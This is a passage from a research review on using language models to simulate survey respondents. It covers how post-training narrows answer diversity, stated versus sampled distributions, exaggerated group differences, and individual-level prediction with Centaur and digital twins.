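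Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reached a third conclusion, attributing the narrowing to preference training. Liu collected ten written answers to each of several hundred factual questions and counted the questions on which all ten amounted to the same answer. In a family of models based on Mistral-7B, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training. But a small version of Tulu 3 reached only 0.5% at the end of its post-training, while a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reached 28.5%. Because the count includes only complete agreement, it could easily miss the partial narrowing that Ziaei found in the larger Tulu 3.

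The training data may explain the rest of the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of OLMo 3 through the same stages with different data. When the supervised examples came from only two other models, variety fell steeply during supervised fine-tuning. When they came from many sources, variety fell most sharply during preference training. There is therefore no general answer to which stage reduces variety most.

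Narrowing does no harm when it only removes wrong answers. This accounted for nearly all the narrowing on some tasks in the OLMo 3 comparison, but on others most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. Narrowing can't help in this way on opinion surveys, which have no wrong answers to remove. Contrary to the simple account of reward training, the comparison also found that reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the old model partly reversed the narrowing, though the effect was modest. One possible reason is that a program that only checks correctness scores all correct answers equally, so training doesn't favour one correct answer over another.

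More training does not by itself narrow a model's answers. Jang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5 that had read trillions of additional tokens, largely computer code, without any instruction tuning. Its average distance from the five targets was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203 and far below the instruction-tuned version's 0.540. They also added varying amounts of the change that instruction tuning makes to a model's weights. The more they added, the further the answers moved from the targets, and adding 125% of the change moved them further away than those of the released instruction-tuned model.

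### Stating a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they reversed the percentages, it answered B every time. When they told it to divide its answers equally between 1 and 5, it always chose 1, so it avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed but did not split its answers equally.

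Each call has no access to the answers from other calls, but it doesn't need them, because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. GPT-4o failed because it gave one token nearly all the probability. On some targets, the scores of the top two tokens were more than 14 points apart, which at temperature T makes the odds at least e^(14/T) to 1. Reducing the odds to 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows at most 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1.

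Without a target, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. This bias also explains why step-by-step instructions for drawing at random did not help, since they begin by telling the model to think of a random number.

The same model described the distributions almost perfectly. Asked for the probabilities, or for a whole list of draws in one call, its average distance from the target was 0.03. Eight ways of asking for a single draw gave distances from 0.43 to 0.52. (Some tuned models can manage a single draw from a simple distribution. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split, closer than its base version.)

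These tests are weak evidence of what a model knows about people, because the prompt already contained the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. The test on Pew's survey questions is better evidence, since the model had to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues first used the standard silicon sample of 100 personas. When they called GPT-4o 50 times with the same persona and question, all the answers were identical in 57% of cases. The distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48), but asking for the distribution in a single call, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22.

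Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated distributions were least accurate, they were still more accurate on average than the personas, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports the same advantage for other models on two other surveys. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On the US General Social Survey, stated distributions scored between 0.011 and 0.023, and single answers between 0.056 and 0.090.

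### Lost, or hard to draw out?

If post-training erased what a model had learned about populations, the distributions it states should be as poor as the answers it samples. Models do learn about populations during pretraining. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 base models trained on the same web text with different amounts of compute. Models trained with more compute predicted World Values Survey answers better, and the amount of compute accounted for 85% of the differences in loss between models.

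Large models seem to keep most of this information through post-training. On SimBench, Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction tuning, when it could state its estimates. Small models are different. OLMo-2-7B's base version did better than its tuned version, which scored −21.4. Bang and colleagues had to read token probabilities from their three smallest models because these could not state sensible percentages. Even large tuned models may have lost some information about the questions that divide people most, where base models still did better, as they did in repeated games.

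A model's stated distribution could also be accurate because of general knowledge about public opinion rather than an ability to imitate the people polled. The tests on new polls don't rule this out.

A stated distribution covers one question at a time. Suppose a model correctly states that half of the residents want to close the city centre to cars and half want higher parking charges. These may be the same people, or the two groups may not overlap. The percentages don't show which is true, but a sample of residents would, and so would a model that predicted a mixture of different speakers. A researcher could ask for the joint distribution of both answers, but ten questions with five options each have nearly ten million combinations. So tuned models still have much of the information about how common each answer is, but it is less clear that they can still produce a population of distinct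 speakers.

### Varied prompts and real answers

When a simulation needs an answer from each persona, for example because the personas will later talk to one another, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the prompt. On each call, they chose at random among four orders for the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three ways of presenting the persona, which gives 36 combinations. With the same 100 personas, the distance from Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

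If a model keeps repeating one answer, almost any added variety would reduce the distance, so a lower distance could mean only that the method adds noise. Party differences suggest that it does more than this. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions on which the gap had the right direction rose from 64% to 76%. But the method relies on a flaw in the model, whose answers change with the order of the options, and nobody has explained why this should bring them closer to real people's answers. A stated distribution is still much more accurate for estimating how many people hold a view.

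Using several models as if they were different respondents adds little, because the models mostly make the same errors. The best combination of all 16 models that Bang and colleagues tested was worth 25 respondents on the older surveys, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

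Giving the model real answers to other questions helps more. On 246 questions from a weekly US poll, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. This rose to 39 respondents when the prompt included the real results of three other questions from the same poll, and to 51 when it included the results of half the poll's questions. Recent results from other pollsters hardly helped, so the gain did not come simply from newer information. Much of it came from closely related questions. For instance, if a model overestimates one politician's popularity, it can use the real figure to adjust its estimates for the others.

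### Training on survey answers

Ziaei tried to correct Tulu 3 by training it further on World Values Survey answers to 15 questions, then tested it on six others. The share of its answers that matched the respondent's rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, compared with 52.6% for always giving each question's most common answer. The spread of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human level, but the overall distribution still moved closer to the real one because the average answers became more accurate.

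Ziaei calculates that the best possible guesses from these personas would keep only about 31% of the spread in human answers. The tuned model kept more than this overall, including 70 to 87% in the five Western countries. It kept less in Nigeria (11%), Ethiopia (16%) and Kenya (25%), so its answers there left out differences between people that it could have predicted from the personas.

One of the questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei calls "never" the socially desirable answer, and an idealised speaker would certainly give it. It is also the most common answer overall, so a model that always picks the most likely answer would give it too. GPT-4o's answers were just as uniform. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for a distribution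 and sampled answers from it, the spread returned but accuracy fell by 12 points, as usually happens when a random draw replaces a best guess.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the tuned model's answers, but that model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ziaei also trained a smaller Qwen model with ordinary log loss, which should preserve the full distribution in the token probabilities, but did not include it in the temperature test. Its spread of 0.68 at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence of how much its sampled answers would vary.

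Reward training on survey data can narrow the range of answers much further. Ziaei rewarded the small Qwen model for each answer according to how common that answer was among real respondents, and the spread of the model's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21. This reward favours always giving the most common answer over matching the real proportions. If people split 60/40, for example, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets an average reward of 0.60, while one that reproduces the split gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

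Training on a wider range of behaviour has worked better. *BehaviorBench* describes two models trained on nearly 650,000 records from games, surveys and research papers. Their scores improved by 46 to 63% for distributions and by 4 to 12% for individuals. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model with similar training. On 15 studies outside its training data, Chiron's average error for response distributions was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for four general models. In one study, three frontier models gave identical answers within each experimental condition.

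Researchers can also train a model on the whole distribution of answers, so that it learns to give each answer a probability equal to the share of respondents who chose it. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained three small models this way, then taught them how answers shift between backgrounds, such as from rural to urban respondents. The published formula for the first step is the mode-seeking divergence, but the answers did not collapse, presumably because the target was as wide as the real distribution.

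Huang, Li and Shao also tested a baseline that such studies often omit, which is to report a small sample of real answers to the target question without using a model. This gave an average error of 0.14. With the same sample available, standard training on distributions reduced a small Qwen model's error from 0.81 to 0.12, so most of the apparent improvement came from the real answers. Their own method reached 0.11, a real but much smaller gain over the sample alone. On questions for which the models had seen no answers, their method reduced the error of untuned models by 31 to 42%, compared with 87 to 89% when a sample was available.

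## Whether models shrink or exaggerate differences between groups

Two studies published in the summer and autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, models made 90 societies look too much alike, while in the other they made people's answers depend far too much on their politics. Much of the conflict disappears when we distinguish the size of a difference between groups from the share of all variation it accounts for.

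### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In 2023 and 2024, the Global Study of Everyday Norms asked more than 25,000 people in 90 societies how appropriate it was to do things like argue at a party or kiss in a public park. The study combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, which people rated from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of every scenario.

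For each scenario, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. The mean ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, depending on the model, so the estimated differences between societies were less than half the measured size. Survey averages differ partly by chance, since typically only about 54 people in a society rated each scenario. Correcting for this raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

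The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Across societies, their estimates had a mean correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey averages. GPT-5 did well on kissing (0.62) and flirting (0.58), but was hardly better than chance on reading a newspaper (0.11) and talking (0.07). Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar, though 15 behaviours are too few to be sure.

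The models' estimates differ less between societies than the real values do, but more than their accuracy justifies. Calibrated estimates would have only r times the real spread, where r is the correlation between the estimates and the real values. Within a society, the models' ratings varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much across scenarios as people's did, so the models don't avoid extreme numbers in general.

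For 16 societies, Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models some of the questions in the local language. Claude's estimated differences between societies grew from 41% to 82% of the measured size, but its correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so its estimates ranked the societies only slightly more accurately. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

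When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But of the 90 sets of real ratings, the American set was only the 4th to 24th closest to these default ratings, depending on the model. By default, therefore, these models predict their own idea of an American, which differs from a typical American respondent.

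About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the sites recruited people in different ways, so some of the measured differences may come from recruitment rather than culture. In that case, the models understate cultural differences by less than the ratios suggest. However, the samples' averages on belief in God and two other values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 about university students specifically only raised its correlation with the students' answers from 0.28 to 0.30.

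### Political views and gender roles

*When Synthetic Users Fail* reports the opposite error. In this benchmark, two Claude models and two Llama models answered as individual respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The researchers then compared the between-group share in the simulated answers with the share among real people:

share = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

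When people are asked whether it is better for the man to work outside the home and the woman to look after the family, their political views account for about 10% of the variation in their answers. In the models' answers, political views account for 60 to 69% of the variation. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

These are the most dramatic results. On the US survey, the median excess over the human share was only 3 to 8 percentage points when models gave single answers, and chance may explain much of that. The human shares come from thousands of people, but each simulated share comes from about 100 respondents. Even if k groups do not differ at all, a sample of n people will show an average between-group share of about

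(k − 1) / (n − 1)

For 100 people, that is 6% with seven political groups and 1% with two sexes. Small samples could therefore produce much of the typical excess, but not a rise from 10% to over 60%. The problem is worse for comparisons between countries, because about 91 respondents per question were spread across as many as 63 countries.

### How a gap can shrink while its share grows

Suppose real answers have a variance of 0.10 between groups and 0.90 within them, while a model's answers have a variance of 0.025 between groups and 0.0125 within them.

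| | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Standard deviation of group means | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Model | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.16 | 67% |

The model's group means are only half as far apart as the real ones, which resembles the result for everyday norms. But the share of variance that lies between groups is 67% in the model's answers, compared with 10% in the real ones, because nearly all the disagreement within groups has gone. This resembles the result for gender roles. A researcher who compared only the group averages would conclude that the model understates differences, even though a person's group almost determines their individual answers in the model's output.

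This is only an illustration, because the two studies asked different questions. Eriksson and colleagues asked models for averages, so there were no individual answers that could vary within a society. People may also write far more about how politics divides opinion on gender roles than about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper.

The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the benchmark either, because the gaps between groups were too wide. Each gap is the difference between the groups with the largest and smallest shares of people choosing an answer at the high end of the scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Small samples also inflate this measure. If exactly half of every group held a view, a sample of 100 people in seven equal groups would still typically show a gap of about 35 points. But some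 gaps are too large for this explanation. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real groups with different levels of education differed by less than five points, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

The answer format probably contributed. The prompt required the model to predict how a specific person would answer, "based only on this profile", and to return a single option. As with the drivers and cyclists, a model that accurately estimates the spread of answers in each group can still turn a small gap into the widest possible one if it always returns the most likely answer. A model that estimates averages does not have to choose one option, and if it has little information about a society, it can give a number close to its estimate for other societies.

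A high between-group share can arise even without this exaggeration. Suppose the seven traits in the profile together account for 15% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, and political views alone account for 10%. A model that returned the exact average for each profile would leave out the 85% of the variation that the traits do not explain. Political views would then account for 10/15, or 67%, of the variation in its answers, although the gaps between political groups would be correct. This could explain much of the gender-role result. It is less likely to explain the result for confidence in banks, because that would require the other six traits together to add less than one percentage point to the 1.5% that political views explain.

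A high share is therefore an error in a silicon sample, because the answers should vary as people's do, but some increase is unavoidable in a set of best guesses.

### Distinctive traits

People also exaggerate differences between groups. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called a trait *representative* of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. A representative trait can still be uncommon. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. But elderly people come to mind because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of them.

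For a trait t, a group G and a comparison group C, Bordalo and colleagues measure representativeness by the ratio P(t | G) / P(t | C). In one version of their theory, the share of the group that people believe has the trait is

believed(t | G) ∝ P(t | G) × [P(t | G) / P(t | C)]^θ

Here θ is the strength of the distortion, and a value of 0 means beliefs are accurate. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, and that θ is 1. For the first group, agreement gets a weight of 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.90, and disagreement gets 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.6) = 0.27. The believed share who agree is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.27), or 77%. The same calculation lowers the other group's share from 40% to 23%, so a real gap of 20 points becomes a believed gap of 54.

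The formula resembles the one for the first numbers that come to people's minds, except that the weight depends on how distinctive an answer is, not how good it is.

The theory also predicts that a group's stereotype depends on which group it is compared with. If 80% of the other group agreed instead of 40%, the believed share in the group with 60% would fall to 36%, although nobody in that group had changed their mind. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 boys. Thirteen of the girls wore T-shirts of one colour, such as purple, and 12 wore another, such as green. When the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers, 35% of participants thought the rarer colour was the more common one. When the boys' green shirts were changed to blue, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue, 46% did. Related experiments in which the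 groups differed along a scale gave less consistent results.

Outside the laboratory, they compared what Americans believed about liberals, conservatives and the two main parties with the answers of liberals and conservatives themselves. The believed difference was larger than the real one in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on scales with six or seven points. In 66 of these comparisons, people judged the positions of the parties, which may really be further apart than their supporters. But in the other 45, people judged a typical liberal or conservative, and the average exaggeration was slightly larger, at 0.66 points. Many studies of beliefs about race and gender, however, have found them roughly accurate.

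A language model could learn this habit from text if people writing about Florida mention retirees out of proportion to their share of the population. But the theory explains only some of the models' errors. When a question has two possible answers, the formula always preserves the direction of the real difference, so it cannot explain reversals such as the one between GPT-6-sol's older and younger Korean personas on penalties for environmental harm.

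### Where models place the American parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested the theory on six models, including GPT-4 and two from the Llama family. They asked where the Republican and Democratic parties stood on ten issues from the American National Election Studies, such as defence spending and health insurance. They compared the answers with the positions that each party's supporters had given for themselves, and measured exaggeration by the number γ in

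believed mean = (1 + γ) × own supporters' mean − γ × other party's supporters' mean

If γ is 0, the belief is accurate. Human respondents who had placed the parties had an average γ of 0.44, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. Suppose the supporters' real means are 4.5 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale, a gap of one point. With a γ of 0.44 for both parties, people would place them at 4.94 and 3.06, a gap of 1.88. With the models' averages, the gap would be between 2.18 and 4.32.

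The models therefore seem to exaggerate more than people do, but the survey dates could explain part of this. The survey series runs from 1948 to 2020, and the example question printed in the paper doesn't include a year. American parties have moved apart since the 1970s, so a model that placed today's parties correctly could seem to exaggerate when compared with answers from earlier decades. The results also differ widely between issues, which the averages don't show.

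There is less evidence that distinctiveness causes the exaggeration. If it does, a model should exaggerate the Republican position more on issues where the most distinctively Republican answers are far more common among Republicans than among Democrats. On the election questions, the average result for Republicans was the opposite of this prediction for Llama 2 and close to zero for GPT-4. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, five of the six models exaggerated the differences on average, but the smallest Llama model understated them.

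Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about this tendency or asking them for reasons. For GPT-4, three such methods reduced an index of stereotyping from 115 to between 25 and 33. However, the index depends on how often, over 20 runs, a model gives the same answer for one party and not the other, so it can fall because the answers become more varied, even if the model still places the parties just as far apart.

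### Do the groups add up to the whole?

All these comparisons require human answers, but the consistency test in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) requires only the sizes of the groups. In a population with equal numbers of women and men, if 60% of women and 40% of men hold a view, then 50% of the population holds it. Silicon sampling uses the same weighted sum to combine its personas.

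Answers from a real survey always add up in this way, because the total and the groups contain the same people. A model's predictions may not add up, because it predicts the answers of the population and of each group in response to separate prompts.

The researchers asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration. Some prompts described only a US citizen with voting rights. Others added the person's sex, then race, education and religion, which gave 395 descriptions at the most detailed level. The researchers combined the predictions for these descriptions into one for the whole population, weighting each by how common that kind of person was in a 2020 election survey.

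When prompts about abortion specified up to three traits, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model most often answered that a woman should always be able to have an abortion as a matter of personal choice. The most detailed personas, which also included religion, most often produced the answer that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. This did not match the real respondents, about 50% of whom had chosen personal choice and 23% the restrictive option.

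*Das Man* is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people repeat without thinking. Li and colleagues argue that a model given a persona reproduces what "they" say in that group, and that the conventional opinion of a society is not the sum of its groups' conventional opinions. The model's predictions for a society and for its groups therefore cannot all describe the same set of real people.

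A model's predictions for groups can be inconsistent with its prediction for the whole population even if its information is consistent. Suppose that 40% of people belong to groups in which 90% favour personal choice, and 60% belong to groups in which 45% do. Support in the whole population is then 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 63%. A model that had this information but always gave the most common answer would choose "personal choice" for the population. If the remaining 55% in the second set of groups agreed on one alternative, the model would choose that alternative for 60% of the detailed personas. The study found the same reversal. Giving only the most common answer probably explains GPT-4's results, because it put at least 95% of its probability on one abortion answer for about 80% of the personas.

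Naming a religion in the prompt may also skew a model's predictions about its members. People who mention being Catholic when they write about abortion may be more opposed to it than other Catholics, and a model may present the Church's position as a member's own because it imitates how outsiders portray Catholics (out-group imitation). So even a model that predicted text perfectly could fail the test when researchers weight its predictions by the number of Catholics in the country.

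A model can also pass the test without representing anyone well. On immigration, the predictions were much more consistent, but mainly because GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. In almost every group, they put more than 95% of their probability on one option. Only about 30% of the real groups were that uniform. Even this figure overstates how much people agree, because the survey averaged only 16 respondents per group, and a group with a single respondent is always unanimous.

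## Whether a model can predict one person

Each detail a researcher adds to a persona prompt reduces the number of people who fit it, and with enough details only one person remains. Even then, the model's answer may be typical of a larger group, either because the model makes little use of the details or because they are irrelevant to the question.

### Sixty people and two slot machines

A person's own earlier choices are the most direct clue to the next one. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) used 67,200 choices that 60 people made between two slot machines. Players could learn what each machine paid only by trying it, and they had more reason to explore in longer games. For each choice, Binz and Schulz gave a Llama model a description of the game so far and took the numbers in its final layer. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict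 the choice from those numbers, and called the combination CENTaUR.

CENTaUR predicted the choices of 52 of the 60 players better than the competing models, which included a specialised psychological model of the task. But CENTaUR used the same weights for everyone, so this is not yet individual prediction. A good model of how people usually play could have produced the same result.

Binz and Schulz then let the weights differ between players. CENTaUR's total log loss on new choices fell from 25,968.6 to 23,929.5, equivalent to raising the typical probability it gave to a player's actual choice from 68% to 70%. The specialised model improved more with the same change. Its loss fell from 29,042.5 to 24,166.0, and the typical probability rose from 65% to just under 70%. This cut CENTaUR's lead by 92%, so most of that lead had depended on the specialised model not allowing for differences between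 players.

Fitting weights to each player also takes a lot of data. These players averaged more than 1,000 choices each, all in one task.

### Centaur and its critics

The later model, now spelled Centaur, is much more general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices. They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It typically gave a new participant's actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

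Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama did in new experiments. One used a story about magic carpets instead of the familiar one about spaceships, another added a third slot machine, and another used logical reasoning problems, which Psych-101 does not include.

When Centaur played by itself, its runs varied much as people do. One task distinguishes players who plan ahead from those who repeat whatever brought a reward. Centaur's runs included both types and mixtures of them, which an average player could not have produced. This supports the population view, but a model can reproduce the mix of strategies without predicting which one a particular person will use.

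The comparison with specialised models also has the same weakness as in 2023. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Separate fitting might remove much of Centaur's lead.

Namazova and colleagues' main criticism is that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to another. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice makes only one mistake, but if it played alone it would never switch. When they reversed the payouts halfway through a game, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. The original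 Llama was worse at predicting choices but switched more convincingly. This test compared the models with a simulated learner, not with people. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, describes complaints that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers found similar problems with memory and reaction times in his own tests. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, consider its understanding of instructions a fundamental limitation. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Someone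 who only wants forecasts could accept Pirolli's point and still use Centaur. The excess digit recall is more serious, because a model that remembers more than people can also predicts their answers wrongly.

Psych-101 contained little information about who the participants were. Binz and colleagues used its successor, Psych-201, to test whether such information improves predictions. Before each transcript, they added the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where they had them. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

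This may be because the transcripts already contain the participant's earlier responses. When a model already has fifty of someone's choices, their age may add little to the prediction. The result is therefore less discouraging for persona prompts, which researchers normally use when they have no earlier choices.

### What a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for money, and repeated these measures two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answers as each participant without seeing that person's answer to the question. The researchers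 also removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

The table shows the results for 150 survey questions. The third column gives normalised accuracy, a common measure that divides each method's accuracy by the participants' own consistency after two weeks. The last column uses the accuracy of always guessing the group's most common answer as a baseline. It shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency each method closes.

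| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to own retest | Distance covered from group answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Decision trees with demographics and survey answers | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
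| Fine-tuned Qwen with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy makes weak predictions look good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes scores from Park's group of 0.83 for simulations based on interviews and 0.74 for those based on demographics. In the current data, a program that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.75.

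The score can also exceed 100%. Someone who says "agree" 80% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "agree" for this person is right 80% of the time, so it would score 118% (80/68).

Claude's predictions were more individual when it had a person's interview and survey answers. With only demographics, its answers agreed with the person's 61% of the time and with the generic answers it gave when no person was described 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with its generic answers 64% of the time.

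Much of the improvement seems to come from facts in the interviews. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the participants' way of speaking, reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might work nearly as well.

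Given similar information, the decision trees did about as well as Claude, but they had learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Claude had no such answers, so it is more useful for a question nobody has asked yet.

Neither demographics nor interview and survey answers helped Claude predict participants' choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the sample's mean choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21 on average. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated players maximising their earnings more than people do.

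A fine-tuned model reached 0.24, but it gave almost everyone the same answer. The median is the single guess with the smallest average absolute error, so a model can beat the sample mean without any information about individuals.

### Digital twins and new questions

A *digital twin* is a model that answers as one real person, using that person's records. The best-known public collection, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Twins built from these answers predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

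For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these participants back for 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, they compared each person's answers with those of their twin and of simpler simulations.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
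| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Random answers therefore score well too, so an accuracy of 0.748 is weak evidence that twins resemble their originals. The difference between using 500 answers and using 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

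The correlation shows a clearer gain from the 500 answers, but at 0.197 it accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Some of that may not come from knowledge of individuals, because a model with no information about anyone still reached 0.080. A likely reason is that some participants saw different versions of a question, and each simulation was given the same version as its human counterpart.

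The kind of correlation a study reports also matters. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlations across people on one question from those across one person's answers to many questions. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that gives everyone the same personality profile can correlate well with each person's profile. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's group calculated the correlation within each person. On the personality questionnaire, Claude with demographics had a correlation of 0.73, but its average error of 0.65 points was no better than that from giving everyone the sample mean. With the interview and survey answers, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47, so in this case the higher correlation did reflect more accurate predictions.

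*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why twins that match a group may reveal little about its members. Suppose a set of twins reproduces every answer in an experiment, and someone then shuffles the answers among the people in each condition. The distributions and the average effect stay the same, but the answers no longer contain any information about who gave them. When the researchers reconstructed 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about who differed from the average. Without that information, twins cannot make up for the missing answers when researchers use them to replace some participants.

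Park's group probably got better results because its interviews and surveys covered subjects close to the questions, such as politics, religion and family. Five hundred answers about personality and economic preferences may have little to do with whether someone would share a particular article. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference. But Wang and colleagues found that newer models and richer information did not reliably reduce the number of people a study needs, even when they added a study of political beliefs, where each person's party was directly relevant.

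### Ordinary statistical models narrow answers too

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, compared language models with methods that do not use text. They used a survey of 1,206 people conducted in Taiwan after the 2024 elections. For each respondent, a model received demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others.

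Always giving the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. Qwen3.5, the best language model, reached 52.1%, and Gemma 3 reached only 47.6%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. The language models were not trained on this survey, but their prompts did include the overall distribution of answers to each question.

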